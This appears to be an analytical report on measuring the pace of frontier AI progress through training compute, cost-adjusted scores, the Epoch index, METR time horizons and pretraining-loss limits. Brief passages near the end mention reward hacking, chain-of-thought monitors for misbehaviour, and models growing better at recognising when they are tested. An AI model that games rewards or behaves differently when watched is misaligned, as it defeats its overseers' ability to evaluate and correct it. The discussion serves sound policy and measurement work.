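On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many considerably fewer. The figure covers both pretraining and post-training, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic did not give a number for any particular model.

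By a rough calculation, such a run takes up only a small part of the company's budget. Assuming a chip performs 10^15 operations a second at full speed and achieves 40% of that in practice, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, Todd's figure for renting Nvidia's H100 chip, the run would cost about $140 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter. The full cost of developing a model is far higher, because the $140 million leaves out experiments, failed runs and staff.

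Developers have mostly kept their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to estimate it from prices. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on LessWrong, starts with what a developer charges for a model, assumes a profit margin and a level of chip efficiency, and infers how many parameters the model uses for each token. For the Claude Opus 4 series, he estimated 650 billion parameters and assumed 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in total. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token then gives about 3 × 10^26 operations.

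After the disclosure, Nesov revised his guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. The same rule gives about 7 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of the earlier figure, although the model's price had not changed. The estimate fell this much because of modest changes to a few assumptions that nobody outside the company can check, so a cost estimate of this kind is weak evidence that training has become more or less expensive.

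Anthropic had corrected an outsider before, in March 2025, when it told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). Some may have been, since "most" allows exceptions. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

Kaplan attributes the low figures to better methods, which he says have contributed more to capability in recent years than larger training runs have. According to 机器之心, he also says that a developer might in future stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations, the size at which some state laws begin to apply. But he calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement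 learning.

The disclosure therefore undermines a common way to look for a slowdown, which is to track the size of the largest training runs. If those runs stopped growing, an outsider might conclude that the frontier had stalled when the developer had only moved computing power from the final run to the research behind it. Anthropic may also be unusual. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. Applying the 10^26 figure to OpenAI or Google would require evidence from them.

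### Comparing models at the same cost

Analysts can correct for cost by plotting each model's score against its cost per task. Most reasoning models appear as a curve rather than a point because users can adjust how long they reason. The Pareto frontier joins the models that no other model beats on both score and cost. Comparing the frontiers at two dates shows how much the score has risen at a fixed cost, or how much the cost has fallen at a fixed score.

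Suppose this year's best model scores 40% at a cost of $1 per task and 55% at its maximum cost of $10 per task. The table shows two possible outcomes a year later.

| Best score available | At $1 a task | At $10 a task | At $100 a task | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 40% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Next year, if developers only allow longer reasoning | 40% | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| Next year, if developers only make models cheaper | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

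If developers only allow longer reasoning, the top score rises by 15 points and a ranking of top scores shows strong progress, but anyone with a budget of $10 or less gets no improvement. If developers only make models cheaper, the same ranking shows no progress, even though a customer with $1 to spend gains 15 points and a 55% score costs a tenth as much as before.

The comparison is only as reliable as its measure of cost, and the price per token is not enough. A model that charges $20 per million tokens and uses 5,000 of them costs 10 cents a task, while one that charges $10 and uses 30,000 costs 30 cents. Failures also raise the cost. If the user can recognise a failure and try again, a model that costs $2 an attempt and succeeds 40% of the time costs $5 per success, while one that costs $4 an attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs about $4.40. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article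 argued that the full price of real work also includes checking the output and having a person approve it, and that this price is probably falling much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

Evaluators also have to run models under comparable conditions. In figures Anthropic published in December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on the company's index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. But 机器之心 points out that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Without the cost of each run, nobody can tell how much of the three-point gap comes from the models. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the cost of every benchmark run.

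Dollars are the right unit for buyers, but a fall in price can reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins as well as better methods. To isolate the effect of better methods, an evaluator would have to hold the amount of computation fixed, and for closed models only the developer knows that amount.

Holding the budget fixed can also hide a danger. If a model can break into a bank's network for $100,000 but not for $100, a comparison at $100 will show no change, although a criminal group or a government could easily pay the higher price. The top score at any realistic budget matters most for judging risk, and the cost indicates how soon many more people will be able to afford the same capability. At Epoch's average rate of decline, the $100,000 attack would cost about $600 two years later.

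## Measuring capability with indices and time horizons

Comparing models at the same cost still requires a score that means the same thing from year to year, and no single benchmark provides one for long. To address this, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, and METR measures tasks by how long they take people.

### Why one benchmark cannot show the pace

Most benchmarks soon become so easy that they can't separate the best models, which researchers call saturation. Ho and colleagues say this usually takes a few years, and sometimes only months. Researchers then switch to a harder test, but they can't compare its scores with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* uses speech recognition as an example. Someone who followed those scores in 2013 might have predicted the scores for 2015, but would have had no warning that reading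 comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

Scores can mislead well before a benchmark saturates. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while the test is too hard, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Steady progress across a series of models will therefore seem to speed up and then slow down.

Leaked answers can raise benchmark scores without any gain in ability. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions unaided and has memorised the answers to 10% of all the questions. It will score about 64%. An equally able successor that has memorised 20% will score about 68%.

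Errors in the benchmark do the opposite. If 8% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model will score about 92%, and its successors will seem to have stopped improving. Scores can also have a floor, since random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test gets 25% on average.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on the statistical model that Ho and colleagues published in 2025. They borrowed the idea from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each AI model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The predicted score is:

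score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. In item response theory, the formula gives the chance of answering one question correctly. Ho and colleagues apply it to the average score on a whole benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

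On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The table shows what the formula predicts for these two models on three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 3.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 96% | 99.8% |
| Medium | 2.1 | 18% | 84% |
| Hard | 4.0 | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The difference in capability is the same in every row, but only the medium benchmark makes it obvious.

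Most models have not been tested on most benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They used overlaps to compare models that had no test in common. Suppose an old model and a middling one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one on a hard benchmark. The middling model's two scores indicate how much harder the second benchmark is, so the old and new models can be compared. In practice, a computer does this for all the models at once, adjusting every capability, difficulty and slope until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores because these had too few links to the rest.

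The scores alone don't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. For example, adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the original scale is about 24 index points.

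The statistical model, which rates each AI system with a single number, accounted for an average of 81% of the variation across benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Its errors differed systematically between developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. A different mix of benchmarks could therefore change which company ranks first. It could also change the measured pace of progress, because the collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and developers may be improving these skills faster than other ones.

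The newest scores are also the most likely to change as more results come in, because the fit tends to overestimate a new benchmark's difficulty when few models do well on it. Older scores seem more stable. When Epoch AI refitted the index with extra data from before 2023, the largest change in any model's rank was from 97th to 102nd.

### How Epoch found the 2024 acceleration

Epoch dated the acceleration of about 90% to April 8, 2024, by fitting two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the record of best scores. Of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, it kept only the 17 that set a new record. It then tried 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint and chose the one that left the smallest squared errors. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

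Two lines will almost always fit better than one, especially when the analyst can choose where they meet. Epoch therefore compared the fits using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, and the two-line fit still scored better on both. When Epoch redrew the 17 points at random 2,000 times, allowing repeats, the two-line fit scored better about 90% of the time on one criterion and 80% on the other.

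That is good evidence that progress sped up, but the timing and size of the speedup are uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for the ratio of the two rates is 1.3 to 3.1. Its range for the date is March 2023 to August 2024, even with 20 months of data after the estimated change. Epoch also didn't test whether a gradual speedup would fit the data as well as a sudden one.

The public models of late 2026 show no slowdown. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days. A year earlier the leader was Gemini 3 Pro, with 154. The best score rose by 20 points in just under a year, compared with the trend of 14 a year since September 2024. Even if Gemini 3 Pro's true score was at the top of its uncertainty range, 158.4, the gain would be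 almost 16 points. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which covers unreleased models too, also shows an acceleration.

### Is one index point always the same amount of progress?

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. Saying that progress has sped up or slowed requires an interval scale, on which each step represents the same amount, as a degree does on a thermometer. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. For some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, succeeding at all would be transformative, and succeeding more often would matter much less. On other tasks, an AI that fails one time in ten may be nearly useless.

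Lewis is right that the scores aren't spaced in equal steps. Ho and colleagues get equal steps by assuming a logistic curve. Stretching the upper part of the scale and squeezing the lower part would preserve the models' ranking but turn a steady trend into an accelerating one. A claim that capability rose "twice as fast" therefore means twice as fast on this index.

The objection matters less when comparing neighbouring periods, because a scale would have to bend sharply at just the right place to hide a halving of the pace from one year to the next. Agreement with a different kind of measure is also reassuring. Ho and colleagues worked out a conversion from capability to time horizon using about 60% of the models whose horizons METR had measured, then tested it on the rest. Their capability scores and the logarithm of the horizon were closely related, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be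 a perfect fit. The two measures aren't fully independent, since both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express AI capability in a unit people already understand. They needed tasks easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025, so they combined three collections. The first is a set of 66 single steps from a software developer's work, each taking one to 30 seconds. HCAST contains longer software tasks, and RE-Bench contains AI research engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

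METR then timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks. It takes the average time of the successful attempts as a task's length and estimates the length of tasks that nobody completed. It also runs each AI model on the tasks and records how often the model succeeds. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

chance of success = σ(β × (log2 H − log2 t))

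Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the model has a 50% chance of success. This is essentially the formula behind the Epoch index, with the logarithm of the horizon as capability and the logarithm of human time as difficulty. But Epoch infers a test's difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR bases difficulty on how long the task takes people.

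Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours and β is 0.6. The formula gives it a 95% chance of completing a one-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a task of about five and a half hours. The 27 hours refer to a person's working time. The AI may need far less, and the figure doesn't mean it can do everything a person can do in 27 hours.

The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models. The first five rows come from data that Epoch AI republished. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and the range comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR had first estimated 14.5 hours for this model.

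| Model | Released | Time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes | 9 to 34 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 29 to 93 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

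The top of the estimated range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon is about three times the bottom, and for Opus 4.6 it is 13 times. The range is wider for Opus 4.6 because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. A time horizon is the task length at which a model starts failing about half the time, which is hard to estimate if the model rarely fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision that added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, already had few tasks that the latest models failed. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

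### The November 2026 results

On November 20, METR published results on a new set of longer and harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year.

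*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, had calculated the same rate for the models of the time. It predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power. By November the pace had not slowed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher looked back on a January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. Extending the trend since 2019 would have given less than 20 hours.

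Estimates from the old and new tasks don't belong on one trend line, because comparing them could show a slowdown that didn't happen. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November is a little over one doubling in nine months, less than half the rate that METR reports. But if the time horizon had doubled every 3.6 months and reached 27 hours in November, it would have been about five hours in February, at the very bottom of the range for Opus 4.6. The old tasks may have made that model look better than it was, or the new ones may be harder for AI than old ones of the same length.

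Changing the tasks can also make progress appear to speed up. METR's January revision shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although its estimate for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed. The ranges around 165 and 131 days overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. But a regulator who compared the old estimate with the new one might conclude that progress had sped up by a quarter.

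### Objections to the time horizon

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace human workers, because its tasks are so unlike real work. METR had itself listed many of the differences. A computer can score every task, which excludes work that requires judgement about what a good result would be. The AI doesn't have to deal with other agents, rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and seldom faces serious consequences for a mistake. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus adds that the measure concerns only software tasks, and that a 50% success rate is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work.

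These are strong objections to reading a horizon as the length of job an AI can take over, but they matter less for measuring pace. If real tasks are always five times harder for AI than test tasks of the same length, every horizon is too long by the same factor, but the doubling time is right. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one, but Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that it has grown along the same exponential path. Marcus also usefully suggests that a saturated test, one too easy to locate the 50% point, can still measure how long a task a model completes 80% or 95% of the time.

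Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between test tasks and real ones is growing, which would make the measured pace wrong. From what OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of AI, Naam calculates that the time horizons in well-known forecasts are more than 30 times longer than those in real work, at an 80% success rate, and that the gap widened between June and October.

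OpenAI's figures give this argument some support. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 23% of internal research tasks requiring two to four hours of human work in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through the two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October horizon is only a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, but the doubling time of five months is close to METR's. The same curves give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is almost no growth. Four numbers are weak evidence, particularly about tasks far shorter than any they cover, but they suggest that agents may have become able to do longer tasks sometimes without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

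Witkin also complains that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, drawn largely from its own circles. To test how much this could matter, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

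METR could still have underestimated the pace of progress if it gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. They would have finished sooner than typical experts, so the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the newest models' estimated time horizons would be too short. ErnestScribbler could not check this without data that METR hasn't released.

The weakness Lewis finds in benchmark scales also applies to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it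 needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours.

This casts some doubt on the speed-up METR saw in 2024, because the best models were moving through that easy range at the time. OpenAI's o1 had reached a horizon of 39 minutes by December. But progress didn't slow when further gains became harder. Over the next 11 months, the best horizon rose to almost five hours, doubling about every four months, so the faster pace was probably real.

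### Tasks without an answer key

METR has responded to the complaints about realism by adding tasks that a computer cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, and on coding and optimisation tasks the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

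Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Automatic scoring also makes a benchmark cheap and repeatable. The skills that are easiest to measure are therefore likely to improve fastest, and a measure built on them could keep rising after progress in judgement had stalled. Open-ended tasks guard against this, but they need human graders, who disagree with one another and may change their standards.

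METR's expenditure horizon, which it proposed in July 2026, uses neither a pass mark nor a human grader. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that it compares how much an AI and a person must spend to achieve the same improvement. The horizon is the budget at which the two achieve equal results. Below that budget the AI is the better choice, and above it the person is.

METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. From interviews with two of them, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvement distinguishable from random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped up training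 by about 1% and 1.5%, respectively. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300.

A speedrun has no maximum score, so it should take longer to saturate than a pass-or-fail test. It also accounts for the cost of the AI's work. But this was a single contest with a very uncertain estimate of what people spend, so it can't yet show a trend.

### How soon a slowdown would show

Suppose the pace on the Epoch index halves tomorrow, from 14 points a year to 7. An analyst fits a line to the scores of new frontier models and checks whether its slope has fallen. Individual models land above or below the trend, so the slope comes with a standard error, the typical size of the mistake that chance produces. For a straight line it is:

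standard error = s / √(sum of (each release date − average release date)²)

Here, s is the scatter of scores around the trend, and dates are in years. The table uses a scatter of 2 points and releases spread evenly from the first day of the period to the last. The final column divides the 7-point fall by the standard error. Statisticians usually want a result of at least 2 before they rule out chance.

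| Period | Frontier models | Standard error, points a year | Fall ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 8 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 4 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 12 months | 8 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The slowdown would stand out clearly after a year with eight models, but not after six months with four. An analyst who announced a slowdown whenever the six-month slope fell to 7 or below would be wrong about one time in ten when nothing had changed, and would miss half of the real slowdowns. Waiting helps more than testing extra models. Doubling the number of models in six months raises the result only from 1.3 to 1.6, while spreading the same four models over a year doubles it to 2.6. A six-month pacing agreement could therefore expire before analysts could tell from the index whether it had worked.

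In practice, detection would probably take longer. The calculation treats the earlier pace of 14 points as exact. If that pace is about as uncertain as the slope Epoch measured after April 2024, the result for a full year with eight models drops from 3.2 to about 2.7. Eight models a year is also an optimistic assumption if the analyst counts only models that set records, as Epoch did when it found 17 in four years. Records become rarer when progress slows, so a slowdown would leave the analyst with even fewer data points.

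Ho and colleagues seem to have detected changes much faster. In their simulations, they caught a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But they flagged a change whenever the estimated slope rose by more than a set ratio, and the false alarm rate was between 14% and 54%, depending on the noise and the period they observed. A test with that error rate may be acceptable for deciding when to investigate further, but it would be a poor basis for penalising a company.

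Measurement uncertainty could hide a slowdown in time horizons for a year, even though their rapid growth should make one easier to see. At the present rate, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 86 hours in six months. If the doubling time lengthened from 3.6 months to 7.2, it would grow to only 48 hours. But if the new estimate is as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6, a measured horizon of 48 hours will have a range of roughly 20 to 260 hours, which includes 86. After a full year, the horizon would be 272 hours at the present rate and 86 hours at the slower one, and a proportionally wide range around 86 would still include 272.

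Comparisons between models are more reliable than those ranges imply. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and the measure of how long humans take to complete them, which affect all models alike when METR tests them on the same set. An analyst can also fit a trend to several models rather than rely on one. The new tasks should narrow the ranges too, as long as the best models still fail enough of them.

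Measuring longer time horizons will be expensive. To measure a horizon of 86 hours, METR needs tasks that take a skilled person more than two working weeks. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun, one human attempt at such a task costs about $13,000. An attempt at a 272-hour task costs about $41,000, and METR needs several attempts at each of many tasks. If progress continues at its present rate, the best models will reach a 272-hour horizon within a year.

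## Pretraining loss as a shared measure of pace

METR has to design long tasks and pay people to attempt them before it can measure a time horizon. Measuring pretraining loss requires only data that the base model has not seen, and companies already track this loss routinely. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed that rival developers use it to agree on limits to AI development.

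### What log-perplexity measures

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Call p the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Log-perplexity is another name for the pretraining loss. Suppose a model gave the right token a probability of 90%, then 50%, then 10%. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, 1.03, is the loss. The perplexity is e^1.03, or about 2.8, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. The 10% prediction accounts for about three quarters of the sum of the three logarithms.

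OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table converts the main figures Pachocki published, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The fourth column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
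|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Major new results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Transformative, but unknown |

### The proposed limit

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model with a pretraining loss of about 0.76 began solving them in quick succession. Pachocki thinks models could start making similarly rapid progress in pretraining research as soon as 2027. AI would then be finding better ways to build AI, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

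He therefore wants companies to agree on a first limit, defined by perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which search a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He doesn't propose a number for the limit, and the window of 0.68 to 0.70 is only where he expects the next surprising abilities to appear.

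There may not be much time to negotiate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out the company's internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

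A company that finds a more efficient training method can train a stronger model without exceeding a cap on compute, but a limit on loss would account for the improvement. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Developers can also measure loss during training, so they could stop before reaching the limit.

### Does better prediction bring new abilities?

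Pachocki first argues that new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He says pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, and later techniques such as reinforcement learning draw them out. He cites the history of OpenAI's models as evidence. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples, and each later fall in loss brought another ability that nobody had trained for directly.

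Mowshowitz accepts the history but questions the causal claim. Nearly everything about AI models has improved over time, so a fall in loss will coincide with new abilities whether or not it caused them. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that no one predicted which ability would appear at which loss. That makes it hard to choose a safe limit in advance.

The best evidence against relying on loss alone comes from Jared Kaplan, who answered Pachocki in December with Anthropic's own loss curve. IT之家 reports his comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI):

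| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

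Lower loss seems to help, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning. Even if o1 and o3 only drew out abilities that their base models already had, as he could reply, that doesn't help anyone setting a limit. GPT-4 was public for 18 months before o1 appeared, and nobody could have told from its loss how much reinforcement learning would add.

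For the same reason, loss is a poor way to detect slowdowns. OpenAI's loss nearly stopped improving between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though Epoch's index was rising faster than before. In 2026 the loss fell seven times as fast, but the best public score on Epoch's index rose only about 1.4 times as fast as its earlier trend. A steeper fall in loss is good evidence that pretraining has sped up, but it doesn't show how much faster overall capability is improving.

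### Does loss stay informative?

Pachocki next claims that loss will remain useful as benchmarks become saturated. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely saturated the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and most of today's tests would make little sense for those older models. Loss is less prone to saturation because a better model can nearly always improve at predicting the next token.

But loss can't fall below a certain floor, because some tokens are impossible to predict with certainty, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. Only the loss above this floor is avoidable, and nobody knows where the floor is. Suppose it is 0.5. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 37% of the avoidable loss, and another fall of the same size, to 0.61, removes 58% of what remains. If the floor is 0.6, the same two falls remove 48% and 94%.

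Pachocki also concedes that as models approach the floor, the loss will fall more slowly, while each small improvement will correspond to a larger gain in intelligence. The loss curve could therefore flatten even as capability accelerates, and a regulator would need other evidence to distinguish this from a real slowdown.

The test data has already needed replacing once. OpenAI measured GPT-2 and GPT-3 on older datasets, and its code snapshot would understate their general ability because they were trained on different material. Loss stays useful longer than an ordinary benchmark, but comparisons over long periods still need several datasets.

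### Comparing companies with bits per byte

Companies also need to be able to compare their results. Most currently can't, because they use different test data and different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A short token is usually easier to predict than a long one, so a company can lower its loss per token by cutting text into smaller pieces.

Counting the loss per byte removes this effect, because the number of bytes in a file is the same whoever processes it. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts the result from natural logarithms to bits:

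bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

Suppose two companies test their models on the same file.

| Company | Loss per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 4 | 0.90 / (0.693 × 4) = 0.32 |
| B | 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 / (0.693 × 3) = 0.36 |

Company B has the lower loss per token, but Company A's model predicts the file better.

The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for the tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. That rise equals two years of progress at the old rate, so part of the apparent stall after GPT-4 could come from the tokenizer.

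Microsoft has shown that different companies' pretraining losses can be compared directly. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's data, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokenizer, and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte on different data.

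According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic measured its losses on its own data with its own code, so only the shape of its curve can be compared with OpenAI's. Unlike public benchmark scores, though, the curve includes models that outsiders can't test.

Bits per byte corrects for tokenizers but not for training data. A company that trains on a lot of similar code will do better on OpenAI's snapshot than an equally good competitor that trains mostly on prose. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by measuring how well models predict 546 separate domains of English and code, rather than one mixed collection. A shared standard could do the same and keep the files secret, so that no developer could train on them.

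The acceleration of 2026 is also less certain because OpenAI measured loss on only one dataset. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, noting that OpenAI admits it had little test data. The newer models might, for example, have trained on more code resembling OpenAI's, which would lower their loss on this snapshot without an equal improvement elsewhere. OpenAI could test this by publishing the same models' losses on ordinary text and on code from other organisations.

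### Would a limit on loss reduce the risk?

Even a perfectly comparable measure can stop working once it becomes a limit. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people try to hit a target. Kaplan warns that companies could shift their loss by changing how they set up training or format the test.

A developer near a loss limit would want its model to look worse than it is, whereas companies normally want their models to look better. It could cheat by leaving out training data that resembles the test, or by stopping pretraining just above the limit and doing more text prediction later under the name of post-training. Pachocki himself notes that new methods can blur the line between the two stages.

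Honest compliance might cause problems as well. If companies can't improve pretraining, they have more reason to get extra capability from reinforcement learning, perhaps applied to smaller base models. A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what its developer wanted. Kaplan cites Anthropic's automated misalignment scores (lower is better), which fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the pretrained models get larger. This is weak support for his argument, since he acknowledges that the models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

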